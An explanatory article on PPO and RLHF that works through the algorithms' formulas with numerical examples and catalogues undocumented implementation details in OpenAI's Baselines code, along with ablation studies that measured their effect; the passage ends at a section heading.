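# Reimplementations of PPO and RLHF that revealed undocumented implementation details

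## PPO, RLHF and what a paper leaves to the code

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues presented it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler successor to an earlier method, and released code with the paper. Their employer, OpenAI, announced that PPO had become its default reinforcement-learning algorithm. A few years later, PPO became the last stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

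People who later rebuilt PPO and RLHF, many of them graduate students, found that the released code contained many choices that the papers omitted or barely mentioned, and that some of these choices affected the results. Understanding their work requires knowing the algorithms as the papers present them, which are short enough to write out.

### Policies, values and advantages

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and moves to a new state, repeating this until the episode ends. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Here a neural network with weights θ computes it. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount factor γ a little below 1, so that a reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. Training adjusts θ to make the expected return large.

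The value function V(s) is the agent's expected return from state *s* if it keeps following its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus V(s). If an agent can expect 10 more points from its current position in a game, and 12 after a particular move, that move has an advantage of +2.

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, estimate the direction in which to change the weights as

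$$\hat{g} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$$

where the hat marks an estimate. A step in this direction makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. The raw return could stand in for the advantage, but it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of everything before and after it, and this noise grows with the length of the episode. Subtracting V(s) removes what the agent could have expected anyway.

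Nobody knows the true advantage, so the program has to estimate it, and there are two obvious ways to do so. It can look one step ahead and trust the value network for the rest, which gives a steady number that inherits every error in the network. Or it can add up all the rewards that actually followed, which avoids those errors at the price of much more noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, blended the two. Their generalized advantage estimation (GAE) is

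$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}$$

Each δ is the one-step error r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the state that follows *s*. It measures how much better or worse that step turned out than the value network predicted. The estimate is just the one-step δ when λ = 0 and the observed discounted return minus V(s) when λ = 1. Setting γ below 1 biases the estimate no matter how good the value network is, because it gives less weight to distant rewards, whereas setting λ below 1 introduces bias only where the value network is wrong. For simulated robots the PPO paper uses γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, so a δ ten steps later has about 54% of the weight of an immediate one, and a δ fifty steps later has about 5%.

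PPO runs the policy for a fixed number of steps *T* and cuts the GAE sum off there. The 2017 paper prints the exponent in the last term of the shortened sum as T − t + 1 instead of the correct T − t − 1. The error is harmless to readers who know GAE, but copying the line literally would introduce a bug.

### The TRPO constraint

The policy gradient gives a direction and leaves open how far to go. After a large step the agent visits different states, the old advantage estimates no longer describe its situation, and performance can collapse. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on how well the changed policy must do:

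$$\eta(\pi_{new}) \;\ge\; L(\pi_{new}) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{old}(\cdot|s),\, \pi_{new}(\cdot|s)\big], \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here η is the true expected return, L is an estimate of it from the old policy's data, and A_max is the largest advantage in absolute size. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. A program that always maximized the right-hand side could never make its policy worse. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max, which is so large that each update can change the policy only slightly.

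Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the practical algorithm, therefore departs from the theorem in two places. It replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ, and it applies the limit to the average divergence over states, because enforcing it at every single state is impractical:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t|s_t)}\,\hat{A}_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_t\big[\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{old}(\cdot|s_t), \pi_\theta(\cdot|s_t)]\big] \le \delta$$

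The fraction is the probability ratio, which divides the probability the updated policy gives an action by the probability it had under the policy that collected the data. A ratio of 1 means no change. TRPO approximates the objective with a linear function and the constraint with a quadratic one, then applies the conjugate gradient method to the result. This is cumbersome, and it does not work with networks that use dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or that share weights between the policy and the value function. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, still starts from the bound.

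### PPO's clipped objective

PPO keeps the probability ratio, writes it r_t(θ), and drops the constraint. It puts the limit into the objective:

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. Suppose ε = 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and an action with an advantage of +2 had probability 0.50 when the agent took it.

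- **Inside the range.** After some training the action has probability 0.55 and the ratio is 1.1. Clipping changes nothing, both terms equal 2.2, and raising the probability further still raises the objective.
- **Outside the range.** The probability has reached 0.75 and the ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however much higher the probability climbs, so this sample no longer pushes the weights anywhere.

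The minimum matters when an update has moved an action's probability in the wrong direction. If the advantage were −2 at the same ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term would be −3.0 and the clipped term −2.4. The minimum is −3.0, which depends on the ratio, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) correctly describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region. The formula removes the incentive to push a ratio outside the clipping range, but the ratio can still end up there because updates driven by other samples change the same weights. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether clipping keeps the new policy near the old one in practice.

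The full algorithm repeats a loop. Several copies of the agent collect data, the program computes the advantages, and it then makes several passes (epochs) over the data in small random portions (minibatches), taking one gradient step per portion. With the paper's Atari settings, eight copies run 128 steps each, and three passes in minibatches of 256 make 12 gradient steps before the program discards the data and collects more. An ordinary policy gradient method takes one step per batch. Schulman and colleagues report that reusing data without a limit often leads to "destructively large policy updates". The objective can also include a squared-error term that trains the value function and an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

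### What the 2017 paper claimed

Schulman and colleagues claimed that PPO keeps some of the benefits of TRPO but is much simpler to implement, is more general (it works with dropout and shared weights), and has better sample complexity empirically, meaning that it learns more from the same amount of experience. They wrote that an ordinary policy-gradient program needs only a few lines changed to use PPO.

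Schulman and his colleagues attributed PPO's performance to its clipped objective. To test this, they varied only the objective and ran each version on seven simulated robot tasks, with three random seeds per task. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

| Objective | Best setting tried | Average score over 21 runs |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no penalty | n/a | −0.39 |
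| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, adaptive strength | target divergence 0.01 | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, fixed strength | β = 3 | 0.72 |

The gap between the top two rows is very large, but the first row's score is below zero only because of a very bad result on one task, HalfCheetah. The evidence for clipping over a KL penalty is weaker. Clipping's score dropped to 0.76 at ε = 0.1 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3, so the choice of ε changed the result by more than the 0.08 gap between the best clipped version and the best penalized one.

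In a separate experiment, Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with "tuned implementations" of TRPO and several other algorithms, and PPO did better on almost all the robot tasks. The paper lists PPO's settings in an appendix but gives none for the other algorithms. Because the programs may have differed in much besides the formulas in the paper, this experiment cannot show how much of PPO's advantage came from clipping. Later researchers ran experiments to test this.

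### Robots, Atari games and random seeds

The robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine, through OpenAI Gym, a library that gives many learning problems a common interface. The seven tasks include HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, in which simple simulated bodies learn to move. The actions are continuous, and the program draws each one from a bell curve whose mean is the output of the policy network. Training in the 2017 paper lasted one million time steps, which took little enough compute to allow a search over settings.

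The second test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari video games that agents learn to play from the screen image using a small set of discrete moves. The paper compared PPO with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient method, and ACER, a more complicated one, on 49 games after ten million time steps each. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over the whole of training, which favors fast learning. When the measure was average reward over the last 100 episodes, which reflects final performance, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

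Two runs of the same program on the same task can produce very different results. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists the sources of randomness: the network's starting weights, the sampling of actions, the choice of minibatches, the environment, and arithmetic on graphics processors, which does not always give identical results. Changing the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator, changes most of these at once. Supervised learning has some of the same randomness, but it trains on a fixed dataset. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its own data, so a small early difference between two runs changes what the agent sees next and therefore what it learns, and the runs diverge further.

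*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts a demonstration by Henderson and colleagues of how much results can vary with the random seed alone. If one algorithm is run ten times with identical settings and the runs are split into two groups of five, the two averaged learning curves (reward plotted against training time) can look as though they came from different algorithms. None of the papers that Henderson's group reviewed used more than five seeds. Their own paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), urged researchers to run many trials and to report every setting and implementation detail, for the baselines as well as for the new method. When a reimplementation of PPO falls short of the published curve, the cause may be a missing detail or a few unlucky seeds, and researchers can tell which only by doing more runs.

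### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF for language models developed through a 2019 OpenAI paper and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows users' instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

**Step 1** is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and a pretrained language model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 training prompts for this step. The result is called the SFT model.

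**Step 2** trains the reward model. The SFT model writes several answers to a prompt, and human labelers mark which they prefer. The reward model is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. If y_w is the preferred answer of a pair and y_l the other, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

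This is based on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and OpenAI's teams chose the constant so that human-written reference answers average zero.

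**Step 3** trains the SFT model with PPO to produce answers that score well. Each token (a word or piece of a word) is one action, the text so far is the state, and the episode is one answer to one prompt. The reward model scores only the complete answer. The reward also includes a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}$$

Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the model in training and the frozen SFT model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep it close to the sort of text the reward model learned to judge. TRPO also uses KL divergence, but to limit the distance between one policy and the next at each update, while the RLHF penalty penalizes distance from the fixed SFT model throughout training. A language model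 trained with PPO has both the clipping and the penalty.

A language model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the **per-token log-probability** is the logarithm of that probability. The log-probabilities of an answer's tokens sum to log π(y|x). For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is −3.22, the logarithm of their product, 0.04. PPO's ratio and the KL penalty both depend on differences between two models' log-probabilities, so an error in the log-probabilities affects both.

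Answers differ in length, but graphics processors work on rectangular blocks of data, so the program fills out the shorter answers with a dummy token, called **padding**, which it must then exclude from every sum and average. A model marks the end of its text with the **EOS token** (end of sequence). This token ends the episode, and producing it is an action the model has to learn, like any other. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), a prepared reference summary consists of the text, then one EOS token, then as many padding tokens as the block requires.

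### DPO, which skips the reinforcement learning

Step 3 is expensive. The computer has to hold three or four models in memory, and the policy must keep writing fresh answers throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around it. The goal of step 3, high reward minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution that one can write down:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{SFT}(y|x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

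The best policy is the SFT model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute, so the formula is no use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

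The reward-model loss needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to one prompt. Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the loss of step 2 with the language model in place of the reward model. RLHF needs reinforcement learning because its reward depends on answers sampled from the policy, and gradients can't pass through the sampling of tokens. DPO samples nothing during training, so it can use ordinary gradient descent. It computes the log-probabilities of two answers already in the data set and raises one relative to the other, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov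 and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among DPO's advantages. Rafailov and colleagues also reported that, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or beat it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The derivation of DPO cannot settle which method produces better results. It shows that the two share an ideal solution, but how close either gets to it from a finite set of preference pairs depends on the program.

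### Implementation details

An implementation detail, as used here, is a choice in the code that the paper omits or barely mentions. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization*, an ICLR Blog Track checklist with links into OpenAI's code, labels GAE "Theory" and many other entries "Code-level Optimizations", a term for details that change how an algorithm trains. One of these entries concerns Adam, the standard routine that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam divides each step by a running measure of the gradient's size plus a tiny constant, epsilon, that prevents division by zero. OpenAI's PPO code sets epsilon to 0.00001 and offers no option to change it. The PPO paper does not mention this value, and common software libraries default to values 100 or 1,000 times smaller, so someone who rebuilds PPO from the paper will get a different value by default.

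Some details are in the paper but easy to miss. The main text of the 2017 PPO paper gives the clipping range as a constant, "say, ε = 0.2". The table of Atari settings instead lists it as 0.1 × α, and only the caption explains that α, which also scales the step size, falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. An implementation based on the main text alone would keep the clipping range fixed on Atari, while the paper's experiments shrank it to zero.

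Suppose a lab publishes method A, and its program shrinks the step size to zero during training. The lab compares it with an older program for method B that keeps the step size constant. A scores 3,000 and B scores 2,200, and the paper attributes the difference to A's new formula. Somebody then adds the shrinking step size to B and gets 3,100. The original scores were correct, but A ranked higher only because of a step-size schedule that neither method's description mentions. Finding this out requires running each method with and without the schedule, on enough random seeds to tell 3,000 from 3,100.

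Similar mistakes in language model code can be harder to notice. If a program uses the same token for padding and for end of sequence (EOS), and then excludes all padding from the loss, it also excludes the EOS token, so the model isn't trained to stop and its answers run long. Human and automatic judges may reward or punish length, so this mistake can change the win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's output) for reasons unrelated to the choice between PPO and DPO.

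## What OpenAI's PPO code does that the paper does not say

OpenAI released its PPO program in Baselines, a public repository of reinforcement-learning code. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) lists nine "code-level optimizations" that the program adds to the core algorithm. Most of them would work equally well in a TRPO program, but the TRPO programs PPO was compared against lacked them.

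The choices are easy to miss because they are spread across several files. The training loop in *ppo2.py* takes up only 224 lines, and a companion file computes the loss. Reward scaling happens in a wrapper around the simulated environment, and the routine that sets PPO's starting weights is in the folder for a different algorithm, A2C.

### Value clipping

The value network learns by reducing the squared difference between its prediction and a target, which the program computes by adding the GAE advantage to the old prediction. Schulman and colleagues give exactly this plain squared error as the loss. Baselines uses a different one:

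$$L^{V} = \max\Big[(V_\theta - V_{targ})^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\theta,\, V_{old}-\epsilon,\, V_{old}+\epsilon) - V_{targ}\big)^2\Big]$$

V_old is the value the network predicted for the state when the agent collected the data, and ε is the same clipping range PPO uses for its probability ratio. A comment in a copy of the loss file hosted on Hugging Face gives the purpose of value clipping as "to reduce variability during Critic training" (the critic is the value network).

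Suppose the old prediction was 1.0, the network now predicts 2.0, the target is 2.5 and ε is 0.2.

- The unclipped loss is (2.0 − 2.5)² = 0.25.
- Clipping pulls the prediction back to 1.2, the top of the allowed range, so the clipped loss is (1.2 − 2.5)² = 1.69.

The program takes the larger number, 1.69. This number depends only on the old prediction, the range and the target, none of which changes when the weights change, so its gradient is zero. The network's prediction is still 0.5 below the target, but this sample stops contributing to training until after the next round of data collection, when the program replaces the old prediction with a new one.

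If the prediction had moved the wrong way, from 1.0 to 0.5, the unclipped loss would be 4.0 and the clipped one 2.89. The unclipped loss is now larger, and it depends on the weights, so the gradient pushes the prediction back up. In general, the gradient vanishes when the prediction has left the range and is closer to the target than the edge it crossed.

PPO's probability ratio has no units, so a range of 0.2 means a 20% change on any task. Value predictions are in units of reward, so the effect of the same range depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward in the example were multiplied by 100, the old prediction would be 100 and the target 250, but ε would still be 0.2. A prediction that moved by 0.2 per round of data collection would need 750 rounds to reach the target, and a run of one million steps at 2,048 steps per round has only 488. Predictions can move faster than this,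 because a single gradient step can overshoot the range and updates for other states change the same weights, but the sample itself stops contributing to the update once the prediction has moved 0.2 toward the target. If the rewards were instead divided by 100, the old prediction would be 0.01 and the target 0.025, and the range would be so wide that clipping did nothing.

According to a code comment in Stable Baselines, a library that grew out of OpenAI's Baselines, value clipping "depends on the reward scaling". The library lets users set a separate clipping range for the value function or turn its clipping off.

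### Reward scaling and reward clipping

Baselines handles the units by rescaling the rewards before PPO sees them. It keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards, tracks the standard deviation of all the sums so far, and divides each new reward by it:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad \tilde r_t = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_t)}$$

Engstrom and colleagues print this procedure as pseudocode. With a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, it gives the following:

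| Step | Reward | Running sum | Standard deviation of the sums so far | Scaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.97 | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1 | about 100 | about 20 | 0.05 |

The same reward is scaled to 1.24 at the third step and 0.05 at the thousandth. The standard deviation stabilizes as data accumulate, but early in training the value network is trained on targets whose scale is still changing. Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, includes the same scheme and warns users that the scaling will be wrong if they have just created the wrapper or recently changed the policy. At the first step the standard deviation is zero, so a program that adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero gets a huge scaled reward. The lagom library leaves the first reward unscaled for this reason.

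Dividing by the spread of the sums rather than of the single rewards makes some sense. The value network has to predict returns, which are discounted sums of future rewards, so the program needs to control the size of those sums. Future rewards aren't available yet, so the program uses the sum of past rewards, which probably has a similar spread. Gymnasium's developers, however, write in a code comment that using the sum "makes no sense" and that they keep it for backward compatibility. They also report that Gym computed the sum incorrectly from version 0.25 until a fix in version 0.27, so two researchers who both used "reward normalization" may have trained on different rewards.

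Normalization usually means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but here the program only divides, because subtracting a constant from every reward can change which behavior is best. If a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls, then staying up for 500 steps earns 500 points and falling after 10 earns 10. After subtracting the average reward of 1, both earn zero, and the robot has no reason to stay up. If some upright steps paid only 0.5, they would now count as −0.5, and falling early would be better than continuing. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any reward. Subtraction causes this problem because episodes can end at different times. In a task that never ended, it would lower every policy's discounted return by the same amount and do no harm.

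After scaling, the program clips each reward to a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10. With the wider range, scaled rewards of 14 and 40 both become 10, so the agent can't learn that one is better than the other. On Atari games, Baselines keeps only the sign, so every positive reward becomes +1 and every negative reward becomes −1. The ICLR Blog Track checklist traces this rule to DeepMind's 2015 work on Atari. DeepMind wanted to use one learning rate for games with very different scores, and acknowledged that the rule hides the size of rewards from the agent.

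### Observations and tanh units

The robot's observations are numbers such as joint angles and velocities, on very different scales. Baselines keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each number, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. If a joint's velocity has averaged 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a reading of 8 reaches the network as 2. The ICLR Blog Track post describes dividing by the variance, which would give 1, but Engstrom and colleagues describe the result as having a variance of one, which requires dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is safe for observations because the network can adjust its weights to make up for a constant shift in its inputs, but subtracting the mean from rewards could change the task.

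The program then clips each normalized observation, usually to the range −10 to 10. Readings that roughly follow a bell curve almost never fall ten standard deviations from the mean, but the clip can matter for a sensor that has barely moved since training began. If its standard deviation so far is 0.001 and it suddenly changes by 0.05, the normalized reading is 50, and the network receives 10. The running statistics are part of what the agent has learned, so a network saved without them performs badly when reloaded.

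Observation normalization also matters because of the networks' activation function. For the robot tasks, the policy and value networks each have two hidden layers of 64 units that use the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any input into the range from −1 to 1. Tanh is nearly flat far from zero. Its slope is 0.42 at an input of 1, about 0.01 at 3, and less than one millionth at 8. A unit that receives large raw observations therefore passes back almost no gradient, and the weights below it hardly learn. With a different activation function, the network might depend less on normalization, so it's hard to judge either choice alone.

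### Starting weights and step sizes

Neural-network libraries initialize weights to small random values by default. Baselines instead uses orthogonal initialization. It fills each layer with a random matrix whose rows (or columns) are perpendicular and of equal length, multiplies the matrix by a scale, and sets the biases (the constants that each unit adds) to zero. Such a matrix does not stretch some input directions much more than others, so signals pass through several layers without becoming very large or very small.

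The scale is √2 for hidden layers, 1 for the output of the value network and 0.01 for the output of the policy network. On the robot tasks, the 0.01 scale keeps the average action close to zero at the start of training. The final hidden layer has 64 tanh outputs, each between −1 and 1, so their vector has a length of at most 8, and the average action can be at most 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 in any dimension. The standard deviation of the actions starts at 1, so at first the agent draws its actions from almost the same distribution in every state. With a scale of 1, the average could be as large as 8 in some states, and the agent would start with a strong, arbitrary preference for certain actions that it would have to unlearn.

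**Learning-rate annealing** means lowering the step size as training goes on. In round *u* of *N*, Baselines multiplies the initial step size by 1 − (u − 1)/N. In a robot run with 488 rounds and an initial step size of 0.0003, the step size is 0.00015 halfway through and about 0.0000006 in the last round. Schulman and colleagues report annealing for Atari only and list a constant step size of 0.0003 for the robots, but the presets in Baselines, which the ICLR Blog Track post reproduces, anneal it in both cases. The training function in GitHub's copy uses a constant 0.0003 unless it is given a schedule. A researcher could therefore run "OpenAI's PPO" on robots with or without annealing, depending on how they launched it.

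**Global gradient clipping** limits the size of each update. The program treats the gradients of all the weights as one long vector and, if its length exceeds 0.5, shrinks the whole vector to that length:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{0.5}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

OpenAI's PPO code clips the gradients of the policy and value networks as a single vector, even when the networks share no weights. Clipping shortens the vector without changing its direction. Suppose that on one minibatch the policy's gradient has length 0.3 and the value network's has length 4.0, because the agent has just reached an unfamiliar state and the value predictions are far off. The combined length is 4.01, so the code multiplies everything by about 0.125 to bring the length down to 0.5, and the policy's gradient drops to 0.037. Bad value predictions thus weaken the policy's update on that minibatch.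 Adam offsets part of this effect because it divides each step by a running measure of recent gradients. If every minibatch's gradient were eight times smaller, the steps would be nearly the same size, so clipping mostly reduces the influence of minibatches with unusually large gradients.

Baselines sets Adam's **epsilon** to 0.00001, a detail that is not on Engstrom and colleagues' list. Ignoring the averaging over recent steps, Adam moves a weight with gradient *g* by the step size times g/(|g| + epsilon). An epsilon of 0.00001 shortens the step by 1% for a gradient of 0.001 and by half for a gradient of 0.00001. With an epsilon a thousand times smaller, the step for the smaller gradient would shrink by only 0.1%. The larger value therefore noticeably slows only the weights with very small gradients.

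### Normalizing advantages in each minibatch

Before computing the policy loss, the program subtracts the mean of the advantages and divides by their standard deviation. It does this inside the routine that handles a single minibatch, so the mean and standard deviation come from that minibatch and not from the whole round of data. In the robot preset, the program shuffles each round of 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches of 64 and repeats this ten times, so each sample is normalized ten times, each time with a different group of samples.

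If the advantages in a round have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean of a random minibatch of 64 will typically be off by about 0.125. An action with an advantage of 0.1 might fall into a minibatch whose mean is 0.15 in one pass and into one whose mean is −0.15 in the next. Its normalized advantage would be about −0.05 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so the program would make the action less probable and then more probable. This sign change only happens to actions whose advantage is close to average, and the errors roughly cancel over ten passes. Normalizing over the full round would avoid it.

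Normalizing the advantages also limits what reward scaling can do. If the rewards and value predictions were all ten times larger, the advantages would be too, and dividing by their standard deviation would cancel the increase. Any effect of reward scaling must therefore come mostly through the value network's targets, clipping range and share of the global gradient.

### Episodes that run out of time

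Almost all Gym environments have a time limit. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 point per step, the episode stops after 500 steps even if the pole is still upright. The agent would have kept earning points if the episode had continued, whereas future rewards are zero once the pole falls.

The difference matters for GAE because the one-step error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) includes the value of the next state. Suppose the value network has learned a value of 100 for a balanced pole, the discounted sum of endless rewards of 1 at γ = 0.99.

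- If the program uses the value of the next state at the time limit, δ = 1 + 0.99 × 100 − 100 = 0. The last action was as good as expected, which is correct.
- If it treats the time limit as a real ending, V(s′) becomes zero and δ = 1 + 0 − 100 = −99.

Baselines treats an episode cut off by the time limit as if it had truly ended, with no future reward. Suppose a pole-balancing task gives a reward of 1 per step, the discount is 0.99, and the value network predicts 100 for a balanced pole. The last action of a flawless episode then gets an advantage of −99. GAE carries part of this error back to earlier actions, so with λ = 0.95 the advantage ten steps earlier is lower by about 54. The training target for the value of the final state becomes 1 instead of 100. Since the network does not see the clock, the same balanced pole has a target of about 100 early in an episode and 1 at the end, and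 no prediction can fit both.

Schulman and colleagues do not discuss time limits, but they handle a very similar case correctly. When a round of data collection ends in the middle of an episode, their formula adds the estimated value of the state where it stopped. Baselines does this at the end of a round but not when a time limit ends an episode. The ICLR Blog Track post acknowledges that programs should add the value in both cases, but its implementation deliberately copies the error to match OpenAI's results. Gymnasium now reports separately whether an episode terminated or ran out of time, so programmers can add the value only when time ran out.

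### What the paper mentions

| Choice | Baselines code | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Value clipping | Larger of two losses | Gives the plain squared error |
| Reward scaling | Divides by the spread of running sums | Not mentioned |
| Reward clipping | Usually ±5 or ±10; sign only on Atari | Not mentioned |
| Observation normalization | Running mean and standard deviation | Not mentioned |
| Observation clipping | Usually ±10 | Not mentioned |
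| Tanh activations | Robot tasks | Stated |
| Orthogonal initialization | Scales of √2, 1 and 0.01 | Not mentioned |
| Learning-rate annealing | Atari and robot presets | Stated for Atari only |
| Global gradient clipping | Maximum length 0.5 | Not mentioned |
| Advantage normalization | In each minibatch | Not mentioned |
| Adam epsilon | 0.00001 | Not mentioned |
| Time limits | Treated as real endings | Not mentioned |

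Engstrom and colleagues call the nine optimizations "not (or only barely) described" in the PPO paper. That is accurate for most of them, but not for tanh, which the paper states plainly. The code also departs from settings given in the paper. For Atari, the paper lists three passes over each round of data and a clipping range that shrinks to zero, while the Baselines preset has four passes and a constant range of 0.1. The paper gives the squared error of the value function a weight of 1. In the code, a factor of 0.5 in the loss file and a default coefficient of 0.5 in the training loop reduce it to 0.25.

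These mismatches do not show that Schulman and colleagues misreported their experiments, because OpenAI rewrote the program in November 2017, four months after the paper, and kept revising it. Engstrom and colleagues read the rewritten version. According to a comment in Stable Baselines, the original PPO implementation had no value clipping. If that is right, the plain squared error in the paper accurately described what Schulman and colleagues ran. Stable Baselines' documentation lists value clipping and advantage normalization among the modifications in the rewritten version that OpenAI did not document. Reading the released code cannot establish which version produced a given figure in the paper.

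A line's presence in the code also doesn't mean that it helps, or that someone had a reason for it. Baselines includes a wrapper for Atari that presses the fire button at the start of games that would otherwise stand still, and according to the ICLR Blog Track post, nobody its authors had heard from at DeepMind or OpenAI knew where it came from. Value clipping might steady training by keeping predictions from jumping, or slow it by discarding samples whose predictions are still wrong, as in the example with the target of 2.5. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger, and the answer could differ between tasks. Experiments can measure it, but the number of on-off combinations doubles with every choice, and Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power to test every combination for only four of their nine choices.

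## Ablation experiments that separated the algorithm from its code

*Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, which Engstrom and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2020, lists the nine optimizations in OpenAI's program and measures their effect on performance. The experiments tested whether PPO outscores TRPO because of its clipped objective or because of these additions.

### Sixteen versions of PPO

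The group tested 16 versions of PPO, one for each combination of value clipping, reward scaling, orthogonal initialization and learning-rate annealing. They trained each version on two robot tasks, Humanoid and Walker2d, using five random seeds at each of several learning rates. For each version they kept only the learning rate with the best average reward, which left 80 agents per task.

Removing one optimization at a time would have required less compute, but it misses cases where the effect of one optimization depends on another. Value clipping is probably such a case, since its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The separate search over learning rates matters for annealing, which halves the average step size over a run. If every version had started from the same learning rate, a gain from annealing might only have meant that this rate was too high.

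Engstrom and colleagues compared histograms of final rewards for the 40 agents that had a given optimization and the 40 that did not. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a significant effect, and the highest rewards in the search required all three. The researchers did not name value clipping as significant, so this experiment does not support crediting it with PPO's gains.

The experiment doesn't show that value clipping is useless, either. Each half of a histogram pools agents with and without reward scaling, so value clipping could help in one group, hurt in the other and appear to do nothing overall. Engstrom and colleagues didn't publish separate scores for the 16 versions, so readers can't check whether this happened. The histograms also seem to include the same five runs that were used to choose the learning rate. Picking the best of several noisy averages favors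 lucky ones, so the scores are probably a little high, although all 16 versions had the same advantage.

### PPO and TRPO, with and without the additions

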